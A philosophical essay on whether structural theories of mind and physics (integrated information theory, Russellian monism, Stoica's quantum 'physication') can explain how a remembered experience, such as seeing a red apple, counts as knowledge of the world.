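Hendren and colleagues present the theory as an answer to Newman. They argue that if we define red only by its relations to other colours, we may miss what makes it red. On their view, red has an internal structure, and its similarity to orange follows from that structure. We can't detect the structure by introspection, because red seems simple, and nobody has yet worked it out from the brain. For now, they describe the structure as a placeholder.

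Moving the structure inside each quality doesn't by itself solve the problem. Kleiner objects that the theory yields a mathematical structure but no account of which parts of it correspond to which features of experience. If the claim were only that some relations among experienced properties have this form, it would be almost empty, as Newman's proof shows. The theory's defenders can reply that they mean particular causal powers, which experiments could in principle reveal. That seems a good reply, and it again depends on understanding causation as more than a pattern.

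According to integrated information theory, only the system with the most integrated information among overlapping systems is conscious. But if Stoica's transformed quantities obey the same law as the originals, a copy in the same state and with the same inputs should have as much integrated information as the original system, so the rule would produce a tie instead of selecting one quantum description.

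### How an inner structure can match an environment

In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) hold that the meaning of an experience is how it feels. That meaning doesn't come from outside, and it is the same in a dream. An experience that exists only for itself might then seem to provide no knowledge of the world. Mayner and colleagues relate experience to the world by asking how well the meanings available to a system suit its surroundings.

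They simulated two small networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 units that are on or off. Eight units receive input from a row of eight sensors. Four more detect patterns in groups of five neighbours, and the last unit switches on when any of those four does. B1 detects "segments", which are two or three adjacent active units surrounded by inactive ones (01110, 01100 or 00110). B2 detects an odd number of active units in the centre (01110 or 00100). With its sensors disconnected and every unit off, B1 had 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, although the researchers calculated only part of the full structure.

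To measure how far a stimulus caused part of this structure, they defined a triggering coefficient:

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability that a group of units is in its present state given the stimulus, and q is the average probability over all possible stimuli. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus makes the state certain, and is set to 0 if the stimulus doesn't make the state more likely. In one case, a stimulus containing a segment gave B1's top unit a coefficient of 0.83. By the formula, the stimulus roughly doubled the probability that the unit would be on, from about 0.44 to 0.87.

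The measure of matching then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the φ value of each distinction and relation by its triggering coefficient. For a relation, use the average coefficient of the distinctions it connects.
2. For a sequence of stimuli, add up these products, counting each distinction or relation only once, at its highest value. The total is large if the stimuli trigger structures that are both rich and varied.
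3. Subtract the total that random stimuli produce. Matching is the largest average difference over any stretch of the sequence.

Mayner and colleagues tested the networks in an environment that mostly produced segments of two or three units, and in another that mostly produced single active units and segments of three. In each condition they ran 32 trials of four stimuli. Network B1 matched the first environment better than the second, and network B2 matched the second better than the first. In each environment, the network built for it also matched better than the other network did. All these differences were statistically significant. This result was expected because the researchers had built each network to detect what its environment produced. It shows that the measure works in a simple case, but it does not show that brains match the world.

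In another test, B1 received the same three-unit segment from three sources. In the first environment, a process produced three-unit segments. In the second, two processes produced two-unit segments that happened to overlap. In the third, all the sensors switched at random. B1 went into the same state each time, so according to the theory it had the same experience, although only the first environment contained anything for the experience to refer to. Conversely, when B1 and B2 received the same three-unit segment, the same units became active in both, but one network interpreted it as a segment and the other as an odd number of central units. The two differed only in how their units would have responded to other patterns.

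A high matching value therefore doesn't guarantee that experiences are true. If two short segments overlap and B1 "sees" a long one, the mistaken experience adds as much to the total as a correct one would. Mayner and colleagues accept that matching need not reflect causes in the environment, but they expect it to in animals, because evolution and learning shape the brain's connections around causes that matter for survival. They also suggest that sleep weakens connections that grew from coincidences. An animal that can act could also move its sensors and discover that an apparent long segment was really two short ones.

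### Reference, truth and luck compared

These theories were not designed to deal with all three ways in which a memory can fall short of knowledge, so some of the answers here are ones their defenders could give but have not published.

| View | What is the woman's memory about? | Can it be false? | What makes it more than a lucky guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow functionalism | The view needs a separate theory of reference | Yes, once that theory gives it a reference | The view needs a separate theory of knowledge |
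| Wide functionalism | Whatever normally causes such states | Yes, if this one had an abnormal cause | The apple caused it in the normal way |
| Neurophenomenal structuralism, with Lyre's answer | Things whose order in space and time her senses preserve | Yes, if the order in her brain differs from the order outside | Her senses reliably register changes |
| Integrated information theory | It has a meaning even if it refers to nothing | Yes, if nothing in the world fits its meaning | Evolution and learning adapted her brain to its surroundings |

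Wide functionalism has the most direct answers, because it includes the apple in its definition of the memory. Integrated information theory, at the other extreme, makes the experience independent of the apple, so it has to explain any connection between them by the history of the woman's brain. A Boltzmann brain with the right causal structure would have the same experience, and only that history could explain why she knows something and the Boltzmann brain doesn't. Both views therefore rely on the past to distinguish knowledge from luck, but only wide functionalism makes the past part of her mental state.

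Kleiner doesn't appear in the table because we can't yet learn anything about apples from an experienced likeness between colours. But Kleiner's answer to Newman, like the others, depends on a relation that we don't define by its pattern alone. Kleiner relies on experienced likeness, Lyre on order in space and time, and wide functionalists and Tononi on causation. A strict structuralist can't accept any of these. But they are still relations, so someone who accepts them has not yet admitted that an observer has an intrinsic nature.

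## Would something beyond structure restore knowledge?

In 1920, the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that physics gives us "knowledge of structural form, not knowledge of content". He thought an unknown content ran all through the physical world and must be the stuff of our consciousness. Stoica quotes the passage in *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* and believes his theorem confirms it. If too many worlds share a structure, perhaps the stuff that has the structure determines which one is ours.

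### Natures behind the structure

Russellian monism develops Eddington's suggestion. Physicists tell us what an electron does and how it affects other things. According to Russellian monists, the electron also has an intrinsic nature, and experience comes from natures of this kind. Panpsychists think these natures are simple experiences, while panprotopsychists think they aren't experiences but give rise to experience in the right arrangement. Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, defend a version of panprotopsychism in which the natures belong to quantum events.

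Russell combined his structural view of physics with the claim that the world consists of events, which we can approach as either physical or mental. He thought this made perception less mysterious. As *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) recounts, people had wondered how light waves could suddenly produce a mental event "apparently totally different from them in character". If Russell was right, we have no reason to think the two differ so much, because we don't know what light waves are like in themselves.

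The best-known difficulty for these views is the combination problem. A brain contains an enormous number of particles, and it is hard to see how their separate natures could add up to one person's experience of a kitchen. Gambini and Pullin think quantum mechanics can help solve it. But a solution would explain only how a subject comes to exist. Russell held that we know the intrinsic nature of our own percepts but not of the apple, so even a Russellian monist has to learn about the apple from its effects.

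Philosophers usually argue for intrinsic natures from consciousness. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, discusses a version that Torin Alter developed from Chalmers's work:

1. Every physical truth is about structure alone.
2. Truths about structure alone imply nothing except more truths of that kind.
3. Some facts about conscious experience go beyond structure.
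4. So even someone who knew every physical truth couldn't work out everything about consciousness from them.

Mărăşoiu rejects the first premise. "A bowl of cherries is on the table" is a physical truth, but he doubts that anyone could fully translate it into statements about particles and fields. The objection is not decisive, because a truth can follow from others without being a translation of them. But if he is right, ordinary physical facts go beyond structure without involving anything mental.

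Stoica's argument doesn't need the third premise. It starts from our knowledge of things like apples, and Stoica stresses that he derives the need for sentience from physics, not from what experience feels like.

### Copies without experience

A zombie is a structural duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. It would give the same answers as we do and produce the same brain scans, as DeBrota and List (2026) explain in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. Chalmers uses zombies to argue that physical facts don't settle who is conscious. His argument normally requires only that we can coherently imagine them, but Stoica concludes that they exist, as our copies in other descriptions.

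In *Observation as Physication*, Stoica (2025) compares the copies to computer simulations. Many people believe a simulation of a person would be conscious if it were detailed enough, down to the particles if necessary. In its own description, a copy already reproduces a person in that much detail. We don't notice these "simulations" because our wavefunction contains them in what he calls an encrypted form. Anyone who thinks a perfect simulation is conscious should therefore accept that the copies are too, unless consciousness depends on something besides structure.

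Stoica says that if he had to define sentience, he would define it as whatever makes an observer-like structure an observer and makes an operator correspond to a particular physical property. This defines sentience by its role, as functionalists define pain, and leaves open whether experience fills that role. On that question, he favours some form of monism, in which physical and mental properties are the same properties seen from outside and inside, and he regards dualism as needless duplication. But he admits that his result doesn't explain what consciousness is.

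### Observation as physication

In Stoica's earlier account, the correspondence between operators and physical properties is unique. In *Observation as Physication*, he proposes that this correspondence was incomplete at the Big Bang and that observation extends it step by step, from what observers already know to what they don't. He calls this process physication and uses it to explain why quantum measurements have definite results.

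Take a particle whose spin nobody has measured. Its state vector is |v⟩, and |u⟩ is the perpendicular vector in the same two-dimensional space. In standard quantum theory, a particular operator represents vertical spin all along, and |v⟩ is usually a combination of "up" and "down". According to Stoica, no operator represents vertical spin yet. If an observer finds "up", vertical spin becomes

σ = |v⟩⟨v| − |u⟩⟨u|,

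where +1 means "up" and −1 means "down". The particle is then definitely "up", although its state hasn't jumped and the world hasn't split into branches. If the observer finds "down", σ has the opposite sign.

A second measurement is harder to explain. Suppose someone prepares the particle with its spin up and then measures its spin along a horizontal axis. The operators for both directions may now have their meanings, and no state has a definite value for both. Stoica looks for the remaining freedom in the equipment, because people see only large-scale properties, such as where a pointer is, and most of the preparing device's microscopic properties have no operators assigned to them. Operators can still be assigned to these properties so that the device disturbed the particle just enough to produce the observed result. If all the assignments had existed since the Big Bang, the universe would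 have needed an extremely contrived initial state to make every measurement come out definite. Stoica thinks that delaying the assignments removes the need for such a state.

The new operators must still fit the law of change, which limits the freedom. If the particle is in a steady vertical magnetic field of fixed strength, its Hamiltonian is H = bσ for some number b. Then σ = H/b, so the Hamiltonian already determines which operator is vertical spin. A particle with equal components at both energies isn't definitely up or down under any assignment that preserves the law. Stoica could answer that the field comes from a magnet with many unassigned properties of its own. He expects the freedom to grow with the number of particles involved, and suggests testing the theory with a preparing device too small to provide enough freedom. But he hasn't shown for a realistic Hamiltonian that even a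 large device provides enough.

There is also a problem with probabilities. Stoica adopts the standard rule, under which the chance of a large-scale state a is

⟨ψ|Pₐ|ψ⟩,

where Pₐ picks out the part of the state vector |ψ⟩ that belongs to a. Once the assignment has placed |ψ⟩ wholly in one large-scale state, this formula gives a probability of 1 for that state and 0 for every other. To get a probability of one half, we have to use the Pₐ of some provisional assignment, made before the observation and then replaced. It isn't clear what kind of fact a provisional assignment would be. Stoica leaves it to future research whether the rule is consistent with his other postulates.

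For memory, the important part of the proposal is that large-scale assignments don't change. Later observations may revise what we infer about a microscopic past, but a red apple on a table remains a red apple. However, Stoica postulates this stability, and none of his five postulates mentions consciousness. The first assignment is for the low-entropy state at the Big Bang, when there was nobody to observe it. He says that assignments reach back into the past, so later observers may have made that one. But their brains are large-scale systems too, so something has to give meaning to the operators for those brains before they can observe anything. In *Are observers reducible to structures?*, Stoica suggests that sentience grounds physical properties in a way that "goes beyond the experience of individual observers". If so, the woman who remembers the apple doesn't give meaning to the operators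 by seeing it.

### Does the privilege have to be mental?

As part of the theory, physicists ordinarily just list which operators are positions and momenta, without mentioning minds. Stoica accepts that this list, together with the state vector, the Hamiltonian and the rule for measurements, completely describes everything we know how to find out by experiment.

Suppose the list is correct as a matter of fact and not convention. In that case, light from the apple reached the woman's eyes and left a trace in her brain. It also reached a camera on the kitchen shelf, which recorded a picture. The picture matches the apple even though the camera experiences nothing, and if the woman had been a zombie, the trace in her brain would have matched the apple just as well. Whether a record is reliable depends on which description is correct and on what happened under that description, and experience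 doesn't make the record match any better.

Sentience does not guarantee knowledge of the external world. A description that contained conscious observers but had a disorderly beginning would be full of conscious Boltzmann brains with false memories. Stoica therefore adds a separate claim, that the privileged position operators are ones for which the universe began in a very special state. But he doesn't explain why sentience should belong to the description with that beginning. People also have experiences in dreams, so there is no general connection between being conscious and being right about the world.

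A physicalist could therefore privilege one description without appealing to experience. They might hold that space is a basic feature of the world and that the position operators are special because they represent where things are in space. Or they might follow pilot-wave theory and say that the world contains particles with definite positions.

Stoica argues that neither proposal helps. All other operators are functions of positions and momenta (setting aside spin and similar properties), so if positions exist, the rival quantities exist too and are just as real. Stoica's analogy is that if there are two apples and another three, then there are five, and it would be arbitrary to call 2 and 3 more fundamental than 5. Stoica also argues that adding particles or some other hidden structure gives a new theory that is again made of relations and has its own symmetries.

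A simple mechanical example shows what this reply can and can't establish. Two balls of masses m₁ and m₂ are joined by a spring, and their positions along a line are x₁ and x₂. Let r = x₁ − x₂. Then r obeys the equation

μ d²r/dt² = F(r), with μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂),

where F is the force of the spring. This is exactly how a single ball of mass μ would move if we attached it by the same spring to a wall. The quantity r is perfectly real, because it has a value whenever x₁ and x₂ do. But nobody concludes that there is a third ball.

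Stoica could answer that we reject the third ball only because we already know what it is for a ball to be somewhere. From the equations alone, r is as good a position as any. This is right, and it is a serious problem for someone who thinks position is only a role in the equations, but not for a physicalist who thinks being somewhere is more than playing that role.

The reply is also a problem for Stoica's own view. If the position operators are special because they are connected with experience, the rival operators are still functions of them, and he has to deny that this gives them the same connection. That seems reasonable, since the difference in strength between two people's headaches is real but isn't a third headache. But a physicalist can likewise deny that every function of positions is a position.

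Stoica further objects that the copies in another description would believe their own operators are the real positions, so declaring that ours are doesn't help. The physicalist can reply that the copies don't believe anything, because a mind needs parts that are really in space. This physicalist agrees with Stoica that some of our structural duplicates have no minds, and disagrees only about what they lack. This reply gives up the purest form of functionalism, but perhaps not physicalism. *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* defines physicalism as the view that consciousness reduces to the structure and dynamics of a stuff that has no "phenomenal powers". On that definition, it can matter whether a structure is really a structure of that stuff.

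If the physicalist instead allows that the copies have minds, privileging a description makes the woman's memory reliable but leaves many minds mistaken. She would need another reason not to worry that hers is one of the mistaken minds, such as the reliabilist's view that only the origin of her own memory counts.

### Would a zombie reach the same conclusion?

When a reader finishes Stoica's article and agrees with it, the reader's copies in other descriptions have brains in the same state. If the copies could speak before falling apart, they would say that they know about the apple in the kitchen, that mere structures could not know this, and that they are therefore more than structures. On Stoica's view, the first of these claims would be false. How can the reader tell that they are not one of these copies?

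Stoica can repeat that a copy's surroundings would soon stop making sense, but he also relies on our awareness of experience. He quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who regards the existence of experience as more certain than that of anything else. A reader who is in pain or sees red has evidence that a zombie doesn't have, whatever the zombie says. Similarly, a man who mumbles "I'm awake" in his sleep gives people who are awake no reason to doubt that they are awake.

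This reply seems good as far as it goes, but it leaves unexplained why we talk about experience at all. If zombies would say everything we say about experience, then experience isn't needed to explain what we say. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll uses zombies to argue for physicalism rather than against it. Stoica asks how consciousness could be the reason we type that we are sentient if it has no effects. He suggests that it acts by helping to determine what the operators mean, without breaking the chain of physical causes. But his zombies have no consciousness and still have the structure that leads to the same typing.

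Suppose the woman knows with certainty that she is conscious. She knows that she seems to remember a red apple, but she would also know this if she were dreaming, or if she were a conscious Boltzmann brain that had formed a moment ago in our description. To infer from this experience that the apple was real, she needs to know that the description containing conscious observers is orderly and that her memory belongs to its ordinary history.

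Stoica can't supply these steps without assuming what the woman wants to establish. He started from the premise that observers know about their surroundings and inferred that observers exist in only one family of descriptions. This is a legitimate way to argue for a theory, as when a biologist starts from the fact that bats find their way in the dark and infers that they use echoes. But the echo theory won't reassure someone who doubts that bats can find their way. Likewise, if the woman already knows about her apple, intrinsic natures might help explain how, but she can't appeal to them to show that she knows.

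### Giving up a single objective world

Stoica assumes that there is one correct account of the world and asks what makes it correct. DeBrota and List question whether there has to be only one. They ask what follows if reality includes first-personal facts, such as the fact that I am now seeing a beige computer screen. This differs from the fact that Christian List is seeing one, which is a fact for everyone.

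The argument is short. For one person it is a fact that "I am seeing a beige screen", and for another it is a fact that "I am not seeing a beige screen". If both facts hold absolutely, they contradict each other, so one coherent world can't contain them both. DeBrota and List conclude that three claims can't all be true: that there are first-personal facts, that more than one conscious subject exists, and that reality is a single coherent world of absolute facts. They call the last claim objectivism. Most theorists keep it and deny that there are first-personal facts; even Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is fundamental, treats it as part of one objective world. Those who accept first-personal facts, and who don't believe that they alone are conscious, have to give up part of objectivism:

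| What they give up | What they say about the screen | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| All facts are absolute | Each fact holds only relative to a subject | A list of such facts leaves out which subject I am |
| The world is coherent | Both facts hold, in different fragments of one world | Logic and science rely on coherent worlds |
| There is only one world | Each subject has a coherent world of their own | No single world includes everything |

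DeBrota and List find a similar conflict in quantum mechanics, where results such as Bell's theorem also count against objectivism under certain assumptions. They think the parallel matters because abandoning objectivism for the sake of consciousness alone would be extravagant. They don't claim that consciousness explains quantum mechanics or the reverse.

Their proposal bears on the part of Stoica's argument where the woman asks which of her copies she is. She can't answer this from a complete objective list of the copies and their memories. If there is a further fact that she is this particular copy, and she is directly aware of it, she may have no reason to think of herself as chosen at random from the list. But most philosophers deny that such facts exist, and she could be aware of which copy she is without knowing whether her memory is true.

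The relational option might seem to fit Stoica's descriptions best, since the apple could be red relative to one and green relative to another. Stoica rejects relational views of physical properties, including the physicist Carlo Rovelli's, because he thinks they too would leave observers knowing nothing. His theorem doesn't establish this if memories match the apples within each description, but DeBrota and List don't try to show that they do. They treat objectivism as a claim about what exists and set aside the question of how we know it. On their third option, the woman's experience of remembering a red apple is a fact in her own world, but a coherent world centred on her could contain that experience and no apple.
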